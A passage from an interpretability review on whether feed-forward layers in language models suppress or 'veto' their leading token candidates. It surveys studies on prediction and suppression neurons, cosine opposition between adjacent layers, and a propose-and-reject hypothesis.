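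Better intermediate readings don't necessarily give better counts of vetoes. The Jacobian lens averages over effects on all later positions, so its top token may be a word the model is disposed to use several words later. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against reading the lens's output as a next-token prediction. Whether a prompt counts as "suppressed" can also depend on the lens. In tests on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) classified 25 prompts as suppressed using the Jacobian lens and 21 using the logit lens, both applied between 61% and 94% of the network's depth.

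The last feed-forward layer is the safest place to look for a veto because only the readout follows it, so top(r) is exactly what the model would have predicted if that layer had contributed nothing. In earlier layers one could use a tuned lens, but one must apply the same translator to the stream before and after the update. Otherwise a difference between two translators could be mistaken for an effect of the layer. The constant c_ℓ must also be counted as part of the stream, not the contribution, for the same reason as the bias in the agreement proof.

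### Telling a veto from its alternatives

A veto is suppression directed at the leading candidate that removes it from first place. To test for one, we need a baseline that reflects the actual contest, and the other strong candidates in the stream provide it. Let K be the layer's average contribution to these contenders, leaving out A and B. The layer's logit difference then splits into two parts:

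```
y_B − y_A = (y_B − K) + (K − y_A)
```

The first part measures the promotion of B and the second the suppression of A. Suppose the example also has contenders D, E and F, with stream logits of 4.5, 4.4 and 4.2. Two different layers could produce the same numbers for A, B and C:

| | y_A | y_B | K | Promotion of B | Suppression of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
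| Second layer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first layer, A received the same as the other contenders and B received more. In the second, B received the same as the other contenders and A received less. To confirm this, one can replace A's share with K and add up again. After the first layer, A still has 5.2 and loses to B's 5.8. After the second, A would have had 6.0 and kept its lead. Replacing B's share with K tests for promotion in the same way. Because K depends on which contenders are included, the result should hold for several reasonable choices, such as the stream's top 10 and its top 50.

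One can check for a near-tie by replacing the layer's contribution with ones the same layer made on unrelated texts. If A often loses first place with these replacements too, an ordinary update was enough to overturn its small lead, and the particular contribution explains little. If A nearly always stays first with the replacements but not with the real contribution, the layer responded to something in this text. Random vectors of the same length would be a weaker control, since a real layer's contributions favour some directions over others.

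We still need to check whether the layer suppresses the leading token because it leads. A layer might lower "people" by the same amount on every text, perhaps to correct a constant excess that earlier layers leave in the stream. This would remove "people" from first place whenever its margin was small, even though the layer was not responding to its lead. We can test this by comparing K − y_A on texts where A leads with its value on texts where A is a contender but trails. If the layer is vetoing the leader, K − y_A should be clearly larger when A leads.

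## Promotion and suppression inside a feed-forward update

To tell whether a layer promoted the new top token or suppressed the old one, we need the scores it gave to particular tokens. Geva et al. (2022) measured these scores for each neuron and concluded that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion. This result is the strongest early evidence against a general veto. Mor Geva was also the first author of the earlier paper that proposed the veto.

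### How one neuron changes a probability

A neuron with activation m and output vector v adds s_w = e_w · (m v) to the logit of token w. The softmax exponentiates logits, so adding to a logit multiplies the probability. If p(w) is the token's probability before the sub-update, its probability afterwards is

```
p(w) × exp(s_w) / Z,   where Z = sum of p(u) × exp(s_u) over all tokens u
```

Z is the same for every token, so the neuron multiplies the probability of w by exp(e_w · m v), up to normalisation. The factors from different neurons also multiply, so a score of 3 from one neuron cancels a score of −3 from another for the same token.

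A token's probability rises only if its factor is larger than Z, the probability-weighted average of all the factors. The probability can therefore fall even when the token's logit rises, as token A's did in the earlier example. Geva and colleagues describe a positive score as increasing a token's probability and a negative score as decreasing it, which is strictly true only before the division by Z.

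### Saturation and elimination events

The experiment used 2,000 random WikiText-103 examples from outside both models' training data. The models were the 16-layer Wikipedia model and a 24-layer GPT-2, each with 4,096 neurons per layer.

Geva and colleagues compared two kinds of feed-forward update. In a saturation event, the update moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays until the last layer. In an elimination event, the update moves the leading token out of first place, and for each example they took the update in which that token fell furthest down the ranking. They excluded saturation events in the last layer, which left 1,579 saturation events and 1,996 elimination events in GPT-2, and 1,184 saturation events and 1,909 elimination events in the Wikipedia model.

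In each event they kept only the 10 "dominant" sub-updates, those with the largest |m| times the length of v. They recorded the highest, mean and lowest of the ten scores for the token that rose or fell, and averaged each over all events:

| Model | Event | Highest | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model | Saturation | 1.2 | under 0.01 | −0.8 |
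| Wikipedia model | Elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

Ten random neurons from the same layer gave much smaller scores, at most about 0.2 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in the Wikipedia model. (The scores are raw dot products. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales them, so 8.5 is not a literal change in a logit.)

Eliminated tokens have mean scores close to zero, and their highest and lowest scores are about equal in size, so the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. If layers removed leaders by pushing them down, we would expect these means to be clearly negative. Promoted tokens usually have at least one neuron that pushes them up much harder than any of the ten pushes them down. The researchers infer that a leader loses first place because dominant neurons raise its rivals, not because they lower the leader directly.

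"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space" also uses this idea to control GPT-2. The experiment fixed the activations of 10 value vectors at 3, using vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank". On 1,225 prompts chosen for tending to produce extremely toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Blocking a list of banned words lowered the share only to 46.9%. So promoting some tokens can effectively displace others, although the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 normally displaces its leading candidates this way.

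### What the scores leave open

The gap between 8.5 and 4.0 is weaker evidence for promotion than it looks, because both promotion and suppression would produce higher scores for the promoted tokens. The researchers selected one set of tokens because they rose to first place and the other because they fell from it. Under either mechanism, a token that rises will usually have received a higher score than its rivals, and a token that falls will have received a lower one.

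The near-zero means are better evidence, but they measure the eliminated token against zero, so we can conclude little from them until we know what the other candidates received. Suppose each of the ten neurons in GPT-2 gave the other leading candidates 0.6 on average and the eliminated token 0.1. The eliminated token would then have lost 5 points relative to the others, and we would call it suppressed. If the other candidates also received 0.1 per neuron and only the new leader received more, we would call it promotion. Geva and colleagues report neither the new leader's score nor the average for the other candidates, so both cases fit the table.

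In the Wikipedia model, promoted tokens also have a mean score under 0.01, so the ten dominant neurons together added less than 0.1 to the logit of a token that was becoming the top prediction. If a near-zero mean shows that a token was not directly eliminated, it should also show that these tokens were not directly promoted. The argument for promotion in this model therefore depends on the highest scores.

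The other 4,086 neurons could together add more to a promoted token's score than the ten dominant ones in the table. Those ten typically account for about 5% of the layer's summed weight, though in some layers they account for over 10%. In GPT-2, random neurons gave promoted tokens a mean score of 0.01. If the remaining neurons averaged the same, they would add about 41 to the token's score, compared with 13 from the dominant ten. Because of rounding, the estimate could be anywhere from 20 to 60, but even the low end is more than the dominant ten add.

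Newer models have the same problem. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to reconstruct a middle feed-forward layer's output from only its ten most active neurons. These accounted for 16% of the output's variance in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Saturation and elimination events may also come from different layers. In a separate count, just over half of GPT-2's saturation events before the last layer fell in layers 20 to 23. The researchers don't break down elimination events by layer. Scores tend to be larger where activations and output vectors are larger, so differences between layers could explain part of the gap between promoted and eliminated tokens.

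### The exception in the last layers

Geva and colleagues also scored the top candidate at every layer, whether or not it was about to be replaced. For most of the network, the mean score from the ten dominant neurons was zero or above, which is consistent with promotion. But in layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of the Wikipedia model, the lowest scores became strongly negative, meaning that dominant neurons in those layers were pushing the top candidate down.

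To find the neurons responsible, the researchers grouped each model's value vectors by direction into 10,000 clusters. They then identified the clusters that produced extreme scores for the leader, beyond ±10 in GPT-2 and ±5 in the Wikipedia model. These clusters contain only 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors and 1.1% of the Wikipedia model's, or roughly 1,700 and 700 neurons. Some are spread over all the layers and promote common tokens such as "the". Others are in the upper layers and promote generally unlikely tokens, such as rare words.

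The researchers suggest that the vectors that promote unlikely tokens are "saturation vectors", which pass on a finished prediction without changing its top tokens. Such a vector can sharply lower the top token's logit and still leave the ranking alone. Suppose the top token has a logit of 12, the runner-up 9 and a rare word 0, and the vector adds −4, −4 and 2. The new logits are 8, 5 and 2, so the top token still leads the runner-up by 3. The vector suppresses the top token relative to the vocabulary as a whole, but it doesn't veto it, because the runner-up drops just as far.

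This reading fits when the neurons are active. They mostly respond when the input has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence, whereas a veto would be most useful when the leading candidate is doubtful. However, Geva and colleagues did not switch the neurons off to check that the top token stayed the same. The reading also can't explain the 100 final-layer composition cases in the earlier hand check, because the leading token changed in all of them.

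### Single neurons and whole outputs

All this work describes neurons by the tokens they favour, which makes sense only if those tokens form recognisable patterns. To test this, Geva and colleagues took 10 random value vectors from each layer and asked graduate students to look for a common theme in each vector's 30 highest-scoring tokens. They did the same for whole feed-forward outputs and for random vectors with matching statistics. The table gives the share of top tokens that belonged to some theme:

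| | GPT-2 (12 layers) | Wikipedia model |
|---|---|---|
| Single value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Whole outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole outputs, without stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |

Whole outputs seem readable in GPT-2 only because many of their top tokens are punctuation or stopwords, very common words like "of". Without those tokens, whole outputs score below random vectors in both models. In the last two layers of the Wikipedia model, the students matched fewer than 4% of the tokens to a theme. The researchers attribute this to the extreme neurons described above.

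The four-case count compares the stream's top token with the top token of a layer's whole output. If the top tokens of whole outputs rarely form a pattern, we would expect them to differ from the stream's most of the time, so a difference is weak evidence that the layer opposes the prediction.

Single neurons remain fairly readable in newer models. Ye and colleagues compared them with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers that predicted properties of a text, such as its sentiment, were 87.6% accurate using neurons and 87.9% accurate using autoencoder features. However, the same test gave 83.7% on a Transformer with random weights, so a high score is not strong evidence that either method has found meaningful units. Ye and colleagues also inspected both sets by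 hand and found that neurons with a clear concept were about as easy to find as autoencoder features with one.

### Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens

Geva and colleagues' annotators looked only at the tokens that a neuron scores highest. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined the whole distribution of scores, in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. They describe three kinds of neuron:

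- A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others nearly unchanged.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set. One example lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary in two. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

Kurtosis and skew separate the first two kinds automatically. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, and the sign of the skew shows whether those scores are high or low. Both are measured relative to the average score across the vocabulary, so this test has a definite baseline, unlike the scores in the elimination experiment.

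Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more numerous. All five copies have this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters have largely the same one. The pattern also matches the earlier exception quite well, since strongly negative scores appeared only in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore revise the 2022 conclusion and say that late feed-forward layers both promote and suppress.

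But these suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress, so they don't behave like a veto on bad candidates. For example, a neuron that suppresses years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that together with the neurons that predict years they give a better-calibrated estimate. Each neuron also suppresses a fixed set of tokens, whichever token leads. If "1970" leads "1971", a neuron that lowers all years equally won't change their order, though it could let "the" overtake both.

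In gated models, the output vector alone no longer determines whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* describes an OLMo-7B neuron that Gerstner and Schütze chose because it is easy to interpret. When the residual stream contains time-related tokens but not "when", the neuron's activation is negative and it promotes "when". When the stream contains neither, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when". Classifying neurons by their output weights, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would put this one in a single class even though it can do both.

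*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) nevertheless extends the weight-based count to a newer design, models that run the same block of layers several times. The proportions of prediction and suppression neurons across their layers tend to resemble those in ordinary models. In most of the looped models, these neurons are concentrated in the final layers, which run only once.

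### Neurons that remove the current word

Feed-forward neurons in the lower half of a network can also suppress tokens, for a different reason. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied the OPT models, which use ReLU neurons and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They searched for token detectors, which are neurons that activate almost only when the current token is one of a small group, usually variants of one word. Each token in the group had to activate the neuron at least 95% of the time, and the group had to account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors.

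More than 80% of these neurons write a vector that points away from the token they detect, compared with about half if the directions were random. One neuron in layer 5 of the 66-billion-parameter model, for example, detects "weather". Its output vector promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which are plausible next words, and suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current word as it builds a prediction of the next one. Earlier accounts assumed that later additions only obscured it.

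This is real deletion, of the kind Elhage and colleagues had suggested and called memory management, but it isn't necessarily a veto. The stream holds "weather" because the model has just read the word, and there is no evidence that the model was about to predict it again. Token detectors could, however, produce the false vetoes described earlier, in which the logit lens shows that the input token is no longer ranked first.

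### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

A feed-forward update can also use the leading token to compute the token that replaces it. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. The logit lens showed "Poland" as the top token in layers 15 to 18. In layer 19, the feed-forward update changed the top token to "Warsaw", which remained on top through the final layer.

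They then tested whether this update depends on Poland. They saved the feed-forward output from layer 19 and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless repeated string, "table mug free China", which contains no hint that a capital is wanted. They replaced several layers because this seemed to be necessary. "Beijing" rose to first place. Across all countries, the right capital typically rose from about tenth place to third, and reached first place in 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising a word succeeded in 53.5% of cases and one for forming the past tense in 7.8%.

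These changes look like compositions, but the new top token depends on the old one. A single vector has only one top token, so the inserted vector cannot itself rank "Beijing" first for China and "Warsaw" first for Poland. Instead, it shifts the prediction from the country already in the stream to that country's capital. In the four-case count, the same vector can produce an override for at most one capital, and every other success must be a composition. This is a good reason not to treat composition as a sign of rejection.

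It is less clear whether the step also lowers the logits of country names. Merullo and colleagues report ranks and the logit difference between country and capital, but neither measure distinguishes a rise in the capital's logit from a fall in the country's.

For 37% of countries, the inserted vector had no real effect, perhaps because GPT-2 only weakly associated the country with its capital. The vectors worked only for one-to-one relations, in which each item has a single answer. In the larger GPT-J, capitalisation transferred well, but capital cities and past tenses gave weaker results. The models made little use of the mechanism when the answer already appeared in the prompt. Removing 24 feed-forward layers from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM cut accuracy by 17% on a task that required copying a colour word, and by 73% when the word also had to be capitalised.

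### Feed-forward suppression in newer models

No one appears to have repeated the comparison of saturation and elimination events on a gated model, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure whether feed-forward layers promote or suppress particular answers. Their results vary with the task.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines questions with three correct answers, which a model has to list one after another. From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers raise the logits of all three answers. At layer 28, both attention and the feed-forward layer begin to lower the logits of answers already given. In the final layers, both raise the answers' logits again, especially for those not yet given. The study suggests that attention supplies the feed-forward layer with the signal for what to suppress. This suppression is closer to a veto than anything in the neuron surveys,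 because it depends on the text and affects answers that the same layers would otherwise promote.

Sublayers can also suppress the correct answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies models counting the characters in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward sublayer in the second-to-last layer accounts for about 4% of probability mass lost to suppression, the attention heads in the last layer for 9%, and the last feed-forward sublayer for 8%. These effects are much weaker in the LLaMA model. But the measure combines a fall in the correct answer's probability with a rise in the wrong answer's, so strong promotion of a wrong answer would also count as suppression.

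*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested an initial suspicion that particular feed-forward layers between 28 and 35 were suppressing the right answer. The test replaced each layer's output in one run with its output from a paired run, over 160 pairs, and found no single layer with a suppressive effect of the expected size. The clearest consistent effects, in layers 27, 28 and 31, favoured the right answer. This rules out one dominant suppressing layer, but smaller suppressive effects spread over several layers could still add up.

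Promotion is also easier to recognise than suppression at the level of features. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to decompose feed-forward outputs in Llama-3.1-8B into features. The tokens that the relevant features raise most are related to the negated concept, while the tokens they lower most are mostly uninterpretable. The paper cites this as a sign that the model mainly builds up the right concept and only secondarily suppresses the wrong one. But an uninterpretable list of lowered tokens may still include the leading candidate, and determining whether the feature pushed that candidate down would require comparing its score with those of the other contenders.

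## Whether layers write with or against what is already there

Token scores can reveal suppression only where a contribution has a readable effect on the vocabulary, and many contributions in the lower half of a network have no such effect. Another approach is to compare the directions of the vectors themselves. If a layer's contribution points against something earlier layers wrote, it removes part of that content, whatever the content means.

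The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

```
cos(x, z) = (x · z) / (|x| |z|)
```

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Csordás and colleagues use it to compare each contribution with the residual stream it joins. In the notation of the update equations, they compute cos(a + y, h) for a whole layer, cos(a, h) for the attention sublayer and cos(y, r) for the feed-forward sublayer.

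They interpret the result in terms of features, which are directions in the stream that represent properties of the text. If all features are at right angles to each other, the cosine is zero for a contribution that only writes a new feature, negative for one that erases an existing feature, and positive for one that strengthens an existing feature.

### What the sign can hide

Csordás and colleagues state two limits of this interpretation. First, many researchers think models pack more features into the stream than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. If so, the features can't all be at right angles to each other, so a new feature may have a positive or negative cosine merely because it overlaps with old ones. Second, a layer may erase or strengthen some features while it writes new ones, and the cosine doesn't reflect the new ones.

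Opposite effects can also cancel out in the cosine. Suppose the stream holds two features with a strength of 1 each, (1, 1), and a layer adds (1, −1). The layer doubles the first feature and erases the second, but the cosine between the stream and the layer's contribution is zero.

Normalisation is a more important complication for predictions, because sublayers and the final readout receive only a normalised copy of the stream. A contribution that points exactly along the stream, or exactly against it but is shorter than the stream, therefore doesn't change what they receive. It changes only the stream's length, which affects how much later contributions can turn the stream. If a stream has length 10 and a contribution has length 3, the new length is 11.3 when the cosine between them is 0.3, 10.4 when it is zero and 9.5 when it is −0.3. A negative cosine could therefore mean that a layer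 erases particular features, or only that it limits the stream's growth.

### Erasing in the first half, strengthening in the second

Csordás and colleagues took their main measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, running on ten grade-school maths problems. The cosine between the first layer's contribution and the stream is near zero, perhaps because this layer mostly gathers information from neighbouring tokens. The cosine is then mostly positive for a stretch of layers. For the rest of the first half, the contributions tend to point against the stream, so these layers appear to erase more than they strengthen. Near the middle of the network, the cosine abruptly turns positive, and the later layers strengthen what is already there. Csordás and colleagues find a similar division in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families generally.

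The contributions change in size at about the same depth. Relative to the stream, they are fairly steady in the first half and drop sharply near the middle, especially in the attention sublayers. They grow again in the last few layers.

Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer to find out what the second half of the model does. From about the middle onwards, the resulting distribution moves towards the model's final one, and the two share more and more of their top five tokens. The researchers also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers contributed and almost none on how the model processed later tokens, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token distribution.

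This suggests that layers refine the prediction more than they oppose it in the part of the network where it forms. But these are averages over whole vectors, which can hide a fall in one token's logit. Geva and colleagues found dominant neurons pushing down the leading token in the last few layers, where the contributions grow again.

### The follow-up on effective depth

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, December 2025) averages the cosines for layers, attention sublayers and feed-forward sublayers, and defines a model's "effective depth" as the point where the average goes from negative to positive. It also tries two definitions based on the logit lens. One is the layer where the divergence from the final distribution falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the overlap between its top five tokens and the final top five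 first exceeds 0.3.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for the instruction-tuned versions on grade-school maths, as a percentage of the way through the network:

| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | Divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
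| 32B | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The sign changes at a fairly stable relative depth, between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in every case but one across twelve models and three sets of problems. The models that DeepSeek derived from Qwen2.5 models and trained to write long chains of reasoning did not switch later than the originals, and harder problems did not consistently change the depth of the switch.

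Hu and colleagues call the layers after the switch "ineffective" for building new features. The term may mislead, because a positive cosine doesn't show that a layer is useless, and Csordás and colleagues found that the later layers matter for the prediction. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. For one small model, the effective depth by the divergence measure was 7% on grade-school maths, but 75% and 89% on the other two problem sets.

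The gap between the table's columns matters more for the veto conjecture. In the 32B model, the contributions begin to strengthen the stream about 14 layers before the top-five overlap reaches 0.3, when fewer than two of the five tokens match on average. Csordás and colleagues place the start of refinement at the sign change. This is compatible with the gap, since gradual improvement may take many layers to reach a threshold. Even so, through much of the network the layers strengthen a stream whose apparent top tokens mostly differ from the final ones, so strengthening the stream does not necessarily strengthen the eventual prediction.

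### Opposition between neighbouring layers

The residual stream is a sum of many contributions, so a layer's cosine with the whole stream can't show which of them the layer opposes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (September 2026) compared the layers' contributions with one another. They computed the cosine between the whole contributions (attention plus feed-forward) of every pair of layers for the same token, over about 100,000 tokens of WikiText.

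Patrawala and colleagues found that contributions from adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, with most averages between −0.3 and −0.15 and the lowest about −0.4. Contributions from layers further apart were mostly at right angles or positively related. This pattern appears in five of the seven model families they examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. They call it the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

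If two contributions are equally long and their cosine is −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first, measured along the first one's direction. The other 96% of the second contribution's squared length is at right angles to the first, so most of what a layer writes is not a simple reversal of the layer before it.

The result fits the erasing phase that Csordás and colleagues found, but probably explains only a little of it. Suppose the stream is the sum of 16 orthogonal contributions of equal length, and the next layer's output opposes only the last of them, with a cosine of −0.2. The output's cosine with the whole stream is then only −0.05.

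GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this systematic opposition between adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training technique that randomly sets parts of a vector to zero, may be a reason. Both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply dropout after their sublayers, although Phi-3 otherwise builds on the design of Llama 2. The paper reports no experiment that isolates dropout, so this remains a guess. The exception matters because much of the evidence on promotion and suppression comes from GPT-2. Its last layers contain suppression neurons even though its adjacent layers do not systematically oppose each other.

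### Two null models

A cosine of −0.2 is very unlikely for unrelated vectors in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between two independent random vectors of this width has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below the mean.

That comparison overstates how unusual the cosines are, because real contributions don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. In the layers where the opposition is strongest, 500 to 800 directions hold 80% of the variance. Patrawala and colleagues therefore built a second null model by pairing one layer's contribution for one token with the next layer's contribution for a different token. These mismatched pairs had a mean cosine of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.1 is about three standard deviations below the mean and the average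 of −0.2 is about six.

The near-zero mean for mismatched pairs also shows that the opposition appears only when both layers process the same token. If it arose because each layer had a typical output direction and those of adjacent layers happened to be opposed, the mismatched pairs would be negative too.

Across tokens and layers, the cosines form two groups, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1, with a dip between them at about −0.1. Patrawala and colleagues count any cosine of −0.1 or lower as a correction. Both null models assume that the two layers are independent, but as the paper points out, they can't be, because the second layer reads a stream that contains the first layer's contribution. Comparison with the null models shows that the opposition isn't due to chance but doesn't identify its cause.

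### Training, tokens and sublayers

The opposition develops during pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. Patrawala and colleagues examined seven saved checkpoints from each of three OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, they saw no consistent opposition 5% of the way through training. By 21%, after about half a trillion tokens, it had begun in the middle of the network, then it spread to more layers and grew stronger. So the architecture alone doesn't produce the opposition, and later training on instructions isn't necessary for it.

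The number of corrections also varies by token. In 79,000 tokens from conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 corrections across the network and "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates, brackets and punctuation generally had more corrections than ordinary content words. The marker that opens every text had none. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections are most frequent for tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as a group of digits inside a longer number.

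Some tokens near the top of the list are weaker evidence than they look. "Jul", "Today", "user", "Knowledge" and "Write" each occur exactly 100 times with a standard error of zero. The experiment used 100 conversations whose prompts all began with "Write", so these tokens probably come from an opening that was the same in every conversation. If so, each token's average is one measurement repeated 100 times.

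In a separate test on 2,000 long documents, the average token had about one more correction for every 1,000 tokens of text before it, which also supports a link with context. This effect is small compared with the difference of 4.8 between a line break and "sustainability".

Within the layers, most of the opposition comes from the feed-forward sublayers. A feed-forward contribution tends to oppose both the preceding feed-forward contribution and the preceding attention one. Attention contributions also oppose feed-forward contributions from earlier layers, but they are positively related to one another. Patrawala and colleagues conclude that feed-forward sublayers mainly make the corrections, while attention may supply the context that determines them. The study of questions with several correct answers suggested a similar division of labour.

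### Changing one layer's contribution

A negative cosine could arise because both layers respond to the same text, without either responding to the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the first layer's contribution and observed the second. If h is the stream before the first layer, they gave the second layer

```
h + (1 + α) c
```

in place of h + c, for values of α from −1 to 1. At α = 0 the run is normal, at α = 1 the contribution is doubled in size, and at α = −1 it is gone. They then measured the cosine between c and the second layer's new contribution.

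As the researchers increased c, the second layer opposed it more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. The pattern appeared in all the layers where opposition normally occurs, although the published curves cover only five examples per layer. Because the researchers changed only c in the input, a common cause can't explain the response.

At α = −1 the cosine became positive, most strongly in the earlier layers, so the second layer partly supplied what was missing. This may be the self-repair that other researchers observe after removing components, though such inputs never occur in normal use, as Patrawala and colleagues caution. The opposition began to weaken when Patrawala and colleagues amplified c to more than about three times its normal size.

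The experiment doesn't show that the second layer's response depends on which layer wrote c. The second layer receives the stream as a single sum, with no record of each part's source. If it always reduces certain directions, it would react the same way to anything along them. One could test this by amplifying a contribution from several layers earlier and checking whether the second layer opposes it equally, but Patrawala and colleagues don't report this control. They favour a simpler explanation than one based on the source of c, which is that c contains some parts that should stay and others that should go, and the second layer reduces the latter.

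### Which directions the next layer reverses

To separate those parts, they computed the second layer's Jacobian J. If the stream entering the layer changes by a small vector Δ, the layer's contribution changes by approximately JΔ. The layer counteracts the change when

```
Δ · (JΔ) < 0
```

Replacing J with its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, leaves this dot product the same for every Δ. A symmetric matrix has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ. This λ is the layer's response along the eigenvector per unit of change in that direction. Along that direction, the layer cancels the change if λ is −1, adds nothing if λ is 0, and adds half as much again if λ is 0.5.

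For each of 50 pairs of layers with opposition, they took the 50 eigenvector directions in which c was largest and plotted their eigenvalues. The values clustered around −1 and +0.5. In 50 pairs without opposition, they had a single peak at zero. The second layer therefore reverses some parts of c and reinforces others, rather than shrinking all of c evenly.

A contribution with only two such directions shows how this works. Let c be 4 units along a direction with eigenvalue −1 and 3 units along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, and suppose the response is linear throughout:

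```
c          = (4, 3)
response   = (−1 × 4, 0.5 × 3) = (−4, 1.5)
net result = (0, 4.5)
cosine     = (4 × (−4) + 3 × 1.5) / (5 × 4.27) ≈ −0.54
```

The first part disappears and the second grows by half. If the shrinking were uniform, the response would point exactly against c and the cosine would be −1. If the second layer also wrote unrelated new content, 10.7 units long and at right angles to both directions, the cosine would be only −0.2. So some of what a layer writes could be completely reversed even though the average across models is modest.

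It is less clear how much of a real contribution this describes. The 50 plotted directions account for somewhat more than 15% of c's variance. A random vector would have about 10% of its squared length in its 50 largest components, so c isn't strongly concentrated in the plotted directions. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative, which suggests that mild opposition extends well beyond those 50 directions.

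The Jacobian is also reliable only for small changes. Its error was about 5% when the researchers changed c by less than a tenth. An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer would cancel a small addition in that direction, but not necessarily everything already there. The symmetric matrix also drops the part of the response at right angles to the change, so it can miss cases where a layer removes one direction and writes another in its place.

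### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues combine these results in their "propose-and-reject" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, one layer writes several candidate features into the stream, and the next layer, whose attention sublayer brings in more context, removes those that don't fit. In their example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", and the next layer might remove the first two because the full number is in the millions.

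This would explain why the reversal is selective, becomes more frequent later in a text and involves both kinds of sublayer. It would also explain why the very next layer deletes the information, which leaves only one layer able to use it first. If deletion served only to free space, it could happen after several later layers had used the information.

Patrawala and colleagues say that they did not test the hypothesis. They never identified a candidate feature, so they don't know whether the reversed directions represent anything like "hundred" or "thousand". A test would change the context so that a different candidate became the right one, and check whether the next layer then kept that candidate and removed the others.

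If the hypothesis is right, it affects tools that read or change the stream at a single layer. A sparse autoencoder trained there would find both lasting features and candidates that the next layer will remove. This might explain why, in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues, an AI grader rated more than half of the active features as irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Transcoders, which learn to predict a component's output from its input, could represent a correction as a response to that input. Patrawala and colleagues think this may be one reason transcoders outperform autoencoders.

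Layers might also counteract steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the stream to change a model's behaviour. A small push along a direction with eigenvalue −1 would largely vanish after one layer. Templeton and colleagues had to amplify some features to as much as ten times their highest natural value, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest pushing along directions that the next layer doesn't reverse. Both connections are plausible, but neither is good evidence for the hypothesis. Poor feature labels would also produce irrelevant features, for example, and nobody has shown that steering is easier along the directions the Jacobian identifies.

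### Other explanations for the opposition

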